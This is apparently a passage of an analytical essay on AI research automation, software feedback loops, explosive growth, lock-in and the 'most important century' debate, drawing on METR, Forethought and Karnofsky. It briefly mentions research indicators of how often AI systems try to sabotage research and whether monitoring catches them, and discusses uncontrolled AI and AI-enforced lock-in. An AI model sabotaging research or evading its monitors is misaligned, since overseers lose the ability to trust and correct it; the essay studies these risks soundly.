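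The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Progress meets the threshold if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI research automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

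### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates how much AI must speed up the researchers for models to improve twice as fast overall.

If software progress speeds up but growth in training compute does not, software progress has to more than double its pace to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold rise. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that rise, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide a growing speed-up to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that the labour speed-up needed at present is tenfold.

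Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which she considers a surprisingly good match. But such reports are unreliable and her own range is wide, so the match is weaker support than it looks. A smaller speed-up would be enough if labour mattered more than compute, or if software had already contributed most of the progress.

Her calculation is still useful because it shows how Kwa's estimate in July and METR's in November could both be right. Researchers might have become several times as productive while overall progress only doubled. It also weakens the case for the most optimistic reading of the staff surveys, since even a tenfold gain in labour speeds up model improvement by much less.

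### One fast year or a loop

Doubling the pace of research once is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose that research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, with r equal to one and no duplication of effort. A new tool then doubles research effort but never improves. Software efficiency grows 5-fold in the first year instead of 3-fold, but only 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third. The company ends up seven or eight months ahead of where it would have been, with its software improving at almost the old rate.

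In a self-sustaining loop, progress would have to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, but the company METR studied was rapidly adding chips. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which by itself would multiply effective research input by about 1.6 a year. One year of faster progress at that company can't show whether progress would keep accelerating if compute stopped growing.

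The 15 percent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated comes from asking whether a small improvement in AI produces enough research to pay for the next one. Their test multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one:

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from better software > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research at one, meaning that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes software about 1 percent more efficient. They based this on software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripling each year. They put the effect of software efficiency on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 6.5, so a 1 percent efficiency gain adds about 0.065 points. If one extra point makes research about 15 percent more productive (1 divided by 6.5), software eventually becomes about 15 percent more efficient,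 which adds another point. The research gain per point must be larger than that for each point to lead to more than one further point.

Their figure of 9 percent per point for the actual gain comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI sped up engineers. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported is real, it works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

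The average could hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added 3.4 percent each and the last eight had added 15 percent each, the total would still be fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, for much the same reason that GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the gain. If software progress were tenfold a year, the highest estimate they collected, instead of threefold, the return to research would double and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the measured 9 percent. But the fourfold figure covers only labour, not the need for compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, it becomes a research gain of about 2.1 times, or 5 percent per point, which is below both thresholds.

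The staff reports since then don't clearly change the result. If the speed-up rose from fourfold in March to twelvefold in the autumn, and all of it counted as extra research, the loop would have passed the original 15 percent threshold only if the models improved by less than about seven points over that period. They had been gaining roughly a point a month before that, and METR found the pace increasing, so the loop could be close to the threshold, but these figures don't clearly put it above.

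Cunningham and colleagues describe more direct evidence that AI agents run out of ideas. In one experiment, an agent tried to make a small language model train faster. It found improvements cheaply at first, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People improved the same program at a steadier cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agent's results came from a single run, and a newer model might go further. Still, this is what we would expect if agents are good at finding improvements that people have not yet bothered to make.

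Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. METR had seen internal data when it made this forecast, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The forecast counts against the view that the fast year was a single jump, though more chips could also accelerate progress even if the loop does not sustain itself.

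### What companies could measure next

Much of the outside evidence comes from one organisation, METR, which carried out the assessment of Anthropic and employs Kwa, Cotra and Cunningham. It would help to have more measurements from people outside METR, and to have companies publish their own regularly, even when the results are dull.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Several concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and whether the company's monitoring would catch them. The table lists those most relevant to whether automation is speeding up AI progress.

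| Indicator | What could signal automation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed test score | It falls much faster, for a sustained period | Companies may have to run new tests |
| How researchers spend their time | They move from doing research to checking it | Time-tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| How the company divides its compute | More goes to running AI systems internally | Someone has to classify each use |
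| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | It could also rise because of larger training runs |
| Number of researchers | It falls while research continues | A growing company may hire people anyway |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone does best | Skilled participants are expensive |
| AI's part in major research decisions | People hand over more of the choices | Staff have to report it accurately |

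No single indicator is enough, and the paper recommends using them together. For example, a rising share of AI-written code would mean more if the company also needed less compute to reach the same scores and its researchers had stopped doing that coding themselves. It also suggests that governments collect some of the more sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry-wide totals, which could inform the public without revealing the details that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors.

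Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside AI companies, how those companies divide their research budgets between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, it is unclear whether coding agents now use very little of that compute or a large part of it.

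Their cheapest proposal is to survey research managers about how much more progress their teams would make with twice as many researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, or twice as much of both. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who regularly face the trade-off between researchers and compute. They would also be directly relevant to whether millions of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

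## From faster AI progress to a decisive century

The growth record covered the whole world economy, but a software feedback loop affects only AI. Anyone who argues from the loop to a decisive century also has to claim that faster AI progress will speed up research in other fields, that this research will change the physical world, and that the results will last.

Each premise could fail even if the earlier ones held. AI could invent thousands of promising drugs that still needed years of human trials. Companies could know how to run a factory without workers but lack the materials or permits to build one. And people could rebuild the physical world this century, then rebuild it again in the next.

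### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 paper for Forethought makes the most explicit case that AI would speed up technology in general. They ask how much research effort would have to grow to fit a hundred years of technological progress, at the recent rate, into ten. They apply Charles Jones's equation, which is also the basis for the estimates of r, to the whole economy. They set λ, which measures how much extra research helps, at 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in research effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast. They set β at 2.4, so ideas get harder to find quite quickly. Both values come from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

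If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology in this equation improves by 1.25 percent a year (0.75 × 4 / 2.4). After a hundred years at that rate, it is about 3.5 times as good. For the same improvement to happen in ten years, technology has to improve ten times as fast.

A tenfold speed-up requires research effort to jump immediately by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent to keep up with the increasing difficulty, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Effort would probably rise more smoothly, and it would then have to grow further because the early years contribute less. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to double roughly every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving their equation for perfectly smooth growth gives about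 2,700-fold.

They then estimate how much research effort AI could supply in the ten years after it first matches the total effort of human researchers. Their conservative scenario has no software feedback loop and no growth in the size of training runs. AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available for running AI doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, which includes a feedback loop, effort grows 25-fold a year.

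The paper also at one point gives the lower estimate as ten billion-fold, but the rates in its table multiply to ten million. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, since ten million is still thousands of times more than the calculation requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that even the conservative scenario would bring more than three hundred years of progress in a decade.

### Testing the claim without a feedback loop

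In a summary of the paper, Forethought says the result would hold even without a software feedback loop, even if computing power stopped growing, and even if efficiency improved more slowly. If that is right, the debate over whether r exceeds one matters much less to the decisive-century claim. Technological progress would speed up because AI labour grows much faster than the number of human researchers, whether or not AI progress itself accelerates.

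But in the conservative scenario, only the computing power for training stops growing, while the computing power for running AI still grows a thousandfold. The scenario also assumes rapid efficiency gains without larger training runs, although Davidson has since suggested that such gains might come half as fast.

The table applies the paper's equation to less favourable cases. In the last column, laboratories, equipment and physical labour stay at their starting level. Thinking then counts for 70 percent of research, the share of American research spending that goes to labour.

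| Case | Yearly growth in AI research effort | Years of progress in a decade | With physical resources fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scenario | 25-fold | 660 | 430 |
| Conservative scenario | 5-fold | 280 | 170 |
| Conservative, efficiency gains half as fast | 3.2-fold | 180 | 100 |
| Conservative, no new chips at all | 2.5-fold | 125 | 70 |
| No new chips and efficiency gains half as fast | 1.6-fold | 43 | 27 |

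The claim holds by a fairly comfortable margin even without the feedback loop, but it fails if the supply of chips stops completely and efficiency gains also slow down. Even in that case, a decade would bring roughly three or four decades of progress.

The equation itself is a bigger worry, because it assumes that extra researchers will be as useful after their number has grown ten million-fold as they are today. In a footnote, Forethought tries an alternative suggested by Phil Trammell, in which progress speeds up only with the logarithm of research effort, because the remaining work becomes harder to divide. In this model, ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. The average over the ten years would be only about seven times as fast, so the decade would contain about 70 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their case is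 no longer clear under this model, especially as it ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their calculation makes a large acceleration of research plausible under a wide range of assumptions. Whether the acceleration would be large enough to fit a full century of progress into a decade depends on how many AI researchers can do useful work at once, which nobody has measured.

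### Slow experiments and reluctant governments

Some research can't go much faster, however many researchers work on it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that an ideal trial of how childhood diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years. The Large Hadron Collider took a long time to build, and new drugs have to go through human trials.

Forethought replies that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest ones don't determine its speed. AI researchers could also learn more from existing data and use simulations in place of some experiments. If experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best ones.

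The point about averages is more convincing about the amount of progress than about its effect on the world. Mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics could advance enormously while factories, hospitals and armies changed little. MacAskill said he did not know how much difference knowing all of mathematics would make, and guessed that it might matter less than the invention of the atomic bomb.

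Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems better than people at everything may not speed up technology significantly, because running experiments, setting up supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. AI might also become superhuman in a few areas, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does in general. They therefore make a case for faster AI progress but leave open whether other technology would speed up too.

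People might also choose to go slowly. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument for a delay, apart from the possibility that AI that can do all of a scientist's work is still far off. Governments often make similar choices without any treaty. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui created genetically edited twins, there was an international outcry and he went to prison. No country sold COVID vaccines on the open market. Restrictions on AI could accumulate in the same way, through environmental rules and many other small obstacles. But MacAskill expects the pressure to go ahead to grow as the technology improves, until many countries are able to build factories that copy themselves every month and one of them does. A twenty-year delay would make a forecast for 2035 badly wrong, but it would still leave most of the century for the change to happen.

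### Software, technology and industry

Forethought describes three explosions, each of which helps cause the next. In an intelligence explosion, AI becomes able to do vastly more and better thinking. In a technology explosion, AI uses this ability to speed up research in many fields, which is the stage the century-in-a-decade calculation describes. In an industrial explosion, AI and robots take over production, and the physical economy begins to grow much faster.

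In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill used similar names in a slightly different sense, for three feedback loops that all lead to more or better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms. In the technological loop, it designs better chips. In the industrial loop, AI and robots build the factories that make chips, along with more robots and more factories. The software loop would probably start first because it needs no new chips or factories.

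MacAskill is most certain about the industrial loop. He reported that Davidson gives the software loop only a 50% chance of sustaining itself. Even if it did, Davidson thinks it might make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though the theoretical limit could be a billionfold.

Industry has more room to grow. According to Forethought, people produce energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Solar panels on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could raise the world's energy use a hundredfold, and solar farms in space could capture over a billion times more than that.

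A footnote in the paper shows how fast such an economy might grow before its technology improves. If an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of all factories are building copies, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years, or about 32 percent a year. That is just above the 30 percent that Davidson used to define explosive growth, though at first only the automated part of the economy would grow this fast. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months, so copying a factory may take less than two years.

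The hard part is building factories that need no people. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general dexterity of the best robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expected AI to improve robot control and mass production to make robots cheap. If humanoid robots followed solar panels, whose cost has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, making a billion a year would cut the cost of each robot by about 97.5 percent. MacAskill's confidence in the industrial loop therefore depends on AI and robots being able to do almost everything, including the physical jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

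The loop that would transform the physical world is the most certain of the three and the slowest to begin. A software loop could start it sooner by supplying better AI to design and control the robots. But if the software loop fizzled out in 2030, industry would still have seventy years of the century left to take off.

### Explosive growth without an intelligence explosion

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the researchers who made the first estimates of r for software, expect explosive growth by a different route. In 2025 they left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They explained their view that year in an interview with Patel, who had invested in the company. Besiroglu said that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming,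 transport, law, finance and cities, and each depended on the others.

In their view, inventions come from a whole economy, not just from clever researchers. Making a wire glow is a simple idea, but Thomas Edison had to test many filaments to find one that worked well in a product. He also had to build power plants and lines, because American homes had no electricity around 1880. Similarly, nobody twenty years ago had a design for today's solar panels. Manufacturers improved the panels by making them, while materials and other industries improved too.

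Erdil and Besiroglu therefore doubt that AI software could improve rapidly while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They think the evidence on returns to software research is ambiguous, and they suspect that experiments need more and more computing power. Erdil finds the feedback loop much more convincing if companies also use AI throughout the economy to build more chips and collect more data. AI would then expand the workforce and the stock of machines together. He said China's rapid growth around the 2000s gives some idea of what this would look like, but he expects AI to bring faster growth because China mostly added machines and technology without a comparable increase in workers.

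They also expected it to take longer. Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu's date was somewhat earlier. They reasoned that AI had gained a major new ability about once every three years while companies were increasing training compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and that companies could afford only three or four more orders of magnitude. Part of their case now looks weaker. Erdil doubted reports that AI was already speeding up AI research much, but METR has since concluded that AI probably accounts for most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace.

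Their rejection of the software route also depended on progress being slow. Patel asked how likely a purely software-driven explosion would be if AI matched people by 2027. Besiroglu said "quite high", because computing power could not have grown much by then, so most of the progress would have to have come from software.

Erdil, Besiroglu and MacAskill all think AI that replaces human labour throughout the economy would greatly speed up economic growth, and none of them needs the software loop for that conclusion. Even on Erdil's 2045 date, more than half the century would remain. The software loop therefore matters less for whether the physical world changes dramatically by 2100 than for how suddenly it changes and who controls the process.

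### How an outcome could last

Who controls the process matters for lock-in. Forethought argues that AI could remove many of the weaknesses that have eventually brought down every past regime. The table pairs some of those weaknesses with the developments that might remove them.

| Why regimes and their values fade | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials desert the ruler | Automated armies and bureaucracies that always follow orders |
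| Opponents organise in secret | AI surveillance and reliable lie detection |
| New leaders and supporters have different values | AI supporters that pass on the same values from copy to copy |
| Governments break their promises | AI systems that enforce agreements indefinitely |
| Children reject their parents' beliefs | Technology that shapes what people want and believe |
| Rival states become stronger | A world government with no outside competitors |

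A dictator today needs enough supporters to run the state and stop uprisings, and those supporters can change sides. If AI did their jobs and could not be persuaded to disobey, the dictator would no longer need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries because people could copy the texts unchanged, and a regime could copy its AI officials in the same way.

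Accelerating growth could help one group reach that position. Suppose two countries follow the hyperbolic curve from the first section, which starts at 100 and reaches infinity in year 40, with one country two and a half years ahead. When the second country starts at 100, the leader is 7 percent larger. By year 30 of the leader's curve, the leader is 25 percent larger, and by year 37.5 it is twice as large. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the gap would have stayed at 7 percent. A sudden software explosion inside one company would be an extreme form of the same danger, while the gradual change that Erdil and Besiroglu expect would involve many companies and countries.

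Erdil told Patel that permanent lock-in would be unlike anything in history and that the arguments for it are weak. He said there would be many AI systems with changing values and imperfect coordination, not the single AI with fixed goals that people imagine. Besiroglu added that digital information is not especially durable, since web links soon stop working.

Erdil also thinks economic conditions determine values more than individual decisions do. He says that slavery ended largely because industrial economies had less use for it, and that Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel answered that the Roman economy was sophisticated and still relied on slaves, and that Britain used its power to spread abolition. Even if Erdil is right, his point counts against lock-in only while the economy keeps changing. Patel suggested that technology might eventually run out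 of important discoveries, after which much less would push values in a new direction. Besiroglu agreed that some things might then become fixed.

He doubted that anyone today could predictably influence which ones. A person in the 1500s could hardly have planned to improve the present, and he expected far more change between now and the end of technological progress than there has been since the 1500s. Erdil accepted that people have more influence over the long-run future now than in most earlier periods, perhaps by orders of magnitude, but thought this influence was still very small in absolute terms. That damages the decisive-century claim less than it seems to, because MacAskill's original question compared one period with another, and a small amount of influence can still be the most anyone has ever had.

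Nobody has tested whether AI could keep a regime's values stable for a thousand years. Forethought describes plausible ways to remove particular causes of change, but a regime would have to remove nearly all of them, and keep them out, for its values to last that long. The claim that this century's consequences would last does not depend on lock-in alone, because if a war or an uncontrolled AI killed everyone, the result would be permanent without any technology for keeping values stable.

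### Transformative or most important?

In 2021, a reader of Karnofsky's series objected that he tended to conflate the claim that AI could change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did with the claim that this century is the most important one. The reader argued that the first could be true without the second, because several more revolutions of that size could come before civilization settled into a stable form. The reader thought the number of revolutions still to come could change the probability of the second claim by a factor of ten or even a hundred, but would make little difference to what anyone should do now.

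Suppose there are twenty such revolutions ahead, counting AI, with one in each century and each equally likely to be the most important. This century then has a 5 percent chance of containing the most important one. But if AI accelerates progress so much that twelve of the twenty happen this century, the chance rises to 60 percent. Another commenter defended Karnofsky in roughly this way, arguing that later revolutions might well be as important as AI, but a large share of them could happen in the same century as AI.

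Karnofsky replied that he had given separate probabilities for transformative AI and for this being the most important century. He thought the second, taken literally, was substantially less likely than transformative AI but still had decent odds, because PASTA could pack the events of many centuries into one. He kept the phrase "most important century" because "extraordinarily important century" did not convey the strength of his claim. The reader remained unconvinced, partly because lock-in seemed less likely to them than to Karnofsky and they did not know how much technology was left to discover. Karnofsky said he didn't want his whole case to depend on lock-in.

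Without lock-in or extinction, however, speed is a poor reason to choose this century over the next. If technology advanced ten times as fast from 2040 onwards, the rest of this century would contain 600 years of progress at the present rate, and the twenty-second century would contain 1,000. This century would contain more progress than the next only if progress slowed down or ran out before 2100. Karnofsky's own calculation about the limits of growth puts the end later than that. If the economy grew by 20 percent a year instead of 2 percent, it would still take about 900 years to reach the size he considered impossible. To reach that size in 60 years, it would have to grow about 15-fold every year.

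Speed can still make a permanent mistake more likely, because people and institutions would not keep up with technology. Forethought points out that if everything accelerated equally, including human thought, the same events would happen sooner. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times faster while people thought at their usual speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

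Defences could fall behind for the same reason. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. A fast century would therefore be more dangerous than a slow one with the same inventions. If humanity survived it and its long-term future was still undecided, the next century could matter more.

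## The burden of proof without the growth record

Most people who hear that a startup will be the next Google doubt it before they read the business plan, because almost none of the millions of startups become that successful. Karnofsky thought the reaction "that's too wild" usually rests on a comparison like this. The comparison supplies a prior, which is the probability someone should give a claim before looking at the evidence specific to it.

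A decisive century looks unlikely for two reasons. Only one of a great many centuries can be the most important, and the richest economies have grown at about the same pace for 150 years. In 2021 Karnofsky answered both points with the history of world growth, so anyone who now defends the idea without that history needs another answer.

### One person among a trillion trillion

MacAskill counts people rather than centuries. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even with a billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people would still be to come. If humanity settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way as densely as the Earth, the total would reach a trillion trillion.

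His next premise is the self-sampling assumption, Nick Bostrom's rule that people should, before considering any evidence about their own position, treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. The chance of being among the m most influential of n people is then m/n. If a trillion trillion people ever live, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If a hundred trillion people ever live, it is one in a hundred million.

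MacAskill then argues that the evidence is too weak to overcome such a prior. He measures evidence by its Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies the odds. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Raising the probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million, which would require roughly fifteen such trials in a row.

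Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet one look at the cards is enough to believe they are in that order. But someone who deals a pack in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in this way, because faulty reasoning could so easily explain why people believe it. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and those who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high. The Chinese philosopher Li Si made a similar claim more than two thousand years ago, when he urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

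Karnofsky distrusts arguments this general. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and it is dangerous to reason in a way that would reliably lead them to deny it. That is a good reason to look at the evidence, but it does not make the evidence stronger.

In 2020 MacAskill complained that the case for a decisive century rested on informal arguments, with little data, trend extrapolation or well-understood mechanism to support them. The growth record provided data and a trend, while research automation provides a mechanism and now some measurements from inside AI companies.

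### Which futures the prior counts

Mogensen accepts the self-sampling assumption for the sake of argument and still rejects the tiny prior. That prior depends on the vast future that MacAskill builds into his definition. Suppose N is the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. Someone unsure of N should average the chance of being among the million most influential over all the possible futures:

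prior = E(1/N), not 1/E(N)

E is the probability-weighted average. The two can differ enormously, because short futures dominate the first and long futures dominate the second. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, those futures alone contribute 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the prior is over a hundred million times higher than his.

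MacAskill could add the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived, which would cap the prior at 1 in 100,000. Mogensen answers that nobody can send money to the past, so a philanthropist deciding whether to spend or invest should compare the present only with the future.

Mogensen's correction is right, but it supports some versions of the decisive-century claim much more than others. Almost all of the probability it adds comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, so it fits Parfit's idea of a dangerous period. It adds no support for Karnofsky's stronger sense, in which this century settles the shape of a civilization that lasts for billions of years, because N is astronomical in those futures.

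MacAskill has a second argument that does not depend on priors. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and had no idea how long humanity might last, so they would have done less good with money than we can. Knowledge keeps growing, so later generations will probably do even more good with it. Mogensen replies that the value of investing may have risen as fast as the value of spending. If so, the trend is no reason to wait. Research automation makes MacAskill's argument more pressing in one respect. If AI packed a century of learning into a decade, waiting ten years could be worth as much as waiting a hundred, provided nobody had settled the important questions in the meantime.

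### From one in a thousand to 15 percent

Karnofsky counts in centuries, which gives less extreme numbers. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on how "human" is defined. If the future is as long as the past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all. If civilization lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions.

He then argues that the present is very early in such a history. He finds it reasonable to think that a stable galaxy-wide civilization would begin within the next 100,000 years if it begins at all, or that it has a 10 percent chance of beginning within 10,000 years. On either assumption, any given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for its launch.

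The table shows how strong the remaining evidence must be to reach his 15 to 30 percent. Each factor is the final odds divided by the starting odds. For example, going from a probability of 1 in 1,000 (odds of 1 to 999) to 15 percent (odds of 0.176 to 1) requires a factor of about 180.

| Starting point | Prior for this century | Factor needed for 15% | Factor needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten million centuries | 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
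| One of 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 18,000 | 43,000 |
| Galaxy-wide civilization begins within 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 430 |
| One of the 80 centuries in which growth can continue | 1 in 80 | 14 | 34 |

A factor of 180 to 430 is equivalent to the evidence from five or six independent trials that each just reach significance. This is a heavy burden, but much lighter than MacAskill's. The largest reduction comes from observing that we live early, which relies on neither AI nor the growth record.

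The last row uses the calculation in Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* that growth at 2 percent a year would run out of atoms in about eighty centuries, and assumes that the most important century must fall while growth is fast. MacAskill makes a similar calculation but is more cautious. He says that anyone who sees even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10 percent chance that it falls in the present 10,000 years. Spread over a hundred centuries, that is again 1 in 1,000 per century.

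Some readers doubted the limit because they thought creativity could keep improving life without using more material. Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* responds to them. The exact limit matters less than it seems to. If growth could last ten times as long, the prior would be 1 in 800 and the factors would be about 140 and 340. Other readers accepted the limit but weren't concerned about it. Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, paraphrases them as saying "call me in a few thousand years". They had a point, since this century is only one of the eighty.

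To single out this century, Karnofsky needed evidence about AI, and he began with as little of it as possible. Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" asks what someone could predict who knew only how long people had been trying to build AI with general human abilities, how much they had invested, and that they had not yet succeeded. It adapts methods for the old puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has always risen before. In the simplest of these, Laplace's rule, the chance of a first success within m years, after n years of failure, is:

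m / (n + m + 1)

The field of AI dates from 1956, so by 2021 there had been 65 years of failure. Laplace's rule then gives a 54 percent chance of success in the 79 years to 2100. After 10,000 years of failure, it would give a chance of under 1 percent over the same period. Davidson's adapted methods gave much lower probabilities than Laplace's rule. His best guesses were 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent (with a range of 5 to 35 percent) by 2100. An earlier starting date makes less difference than one might expect, because a large share of all the research and computing ever done would still fall in the coming decades.

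Against this prior, Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 looks modest, since the evidence about AI has to multiply the odds only eightfold. But the other two steps in his chain still need support. If each has a probability of one half, even complete certainty about AI gives only 25 percent for the stronger sense. Someone who starts from 1 in 1,000 has no reason to accept those probabilities, and better measurements of AI research can't justify them.

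### Two percent a year

The objection from steady growth is based on about 150 years of incomes rising by 2 percent a year, which is more data than any other objection in the debate has behind it. As Karnofsky puts it, if AI were about to transform everything, it should at least be speeding up the American economy now. He thought the objection was reasonable, especially as a reason to doubt that transformative AI would arrive by 2036.

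The objection directly threatened the 2021 case because the case's defenders defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. According to Davidson's report that year for Open Philanthropy, Cotra used the term to mean AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, and gave it about an 80 percent chance by 2100. Any strong reason to expect 3 percent growth until 2100 would therefore have been a strong reason to reject her forecast.

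The growth record weakened the case for expecting steady growth, because 150 steady years looked short beside 10,000 years of acceleration, and the broken population loop explained both the acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Davidson gave more weight to the recent figures for the near future, because they are better, and more to the long record for later decades. He also found that most of the forecasts to 2100 he examined assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate, so they can't count as evidence that it will.

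The argument from research automation answers the objection from steady growth differently, though part of the answer only postpones the objection. The claim that AI software will improve faster and faster is compatible with steady growth in national income. But the decisive-century claim requires AI to change the world outside the AI companies, and the objection applies again there.

The stronger part of the answer rests on Davidson's preferred explanation for steady growth, which is that the number of researchers kept rising while ideas became harder to find. If AI increased research effort fivefold each year, as in Forethought's conservative scenario, the same explanation would imply much faster progress. This argument doesn't depend on estimates of the ancient world's population. On this explanation, the 2 percent trend shows what happens when research effort grows by a few percent a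 year, but the dispute is about what happens when it grows much faster.

The growth record offered a precedent as well as a model, and because a model can be wrong, the newer argument still needs a little history. Growth certainly rose a great deal around the industrial revolution. Benjamin Jones's calculation about subsistence incomes shows this without any ancient population figures, and Garfinkel's account of a single transition includes it. One such change is enough to answer the claim that growth rates never change much. It gives no date for the next one, whereas Roodman's curve was meant to. Laplace's rule gives about a one-in-three chance that a run of 150 years of steady growth will end by 2100, but the rule is crude, and the run could end in stagnation rather than faster growth.

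### Thorstad and the growth assumptions

Karnofsky conceded in his post on AI timelines that the people discussing these questions were a small, homogeneous and insular group. He hoped that publishing the case would bring out whatever rebuttals existed. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) offers a detailed rebuttal, aimed mainly at the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will become smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad calls its assumptions about growth "undersupported", though he had called them "implausible" in a 2022 working paper.

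Thorstad begins by arguing that sustained acceleration over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown instead. Ideas get harder to find in nearly every field. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest do not change, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with transistors about ten atoms across.

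He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Much of this succeeds as a criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers claimed that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines, but his only example was the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from early in computing can't show that the relationship will hold over many rounds of improvement. Bostrom assumed that progress had come from a roughly constant research effort, but the effort needed to keep improving chips had risen eighteenfold.

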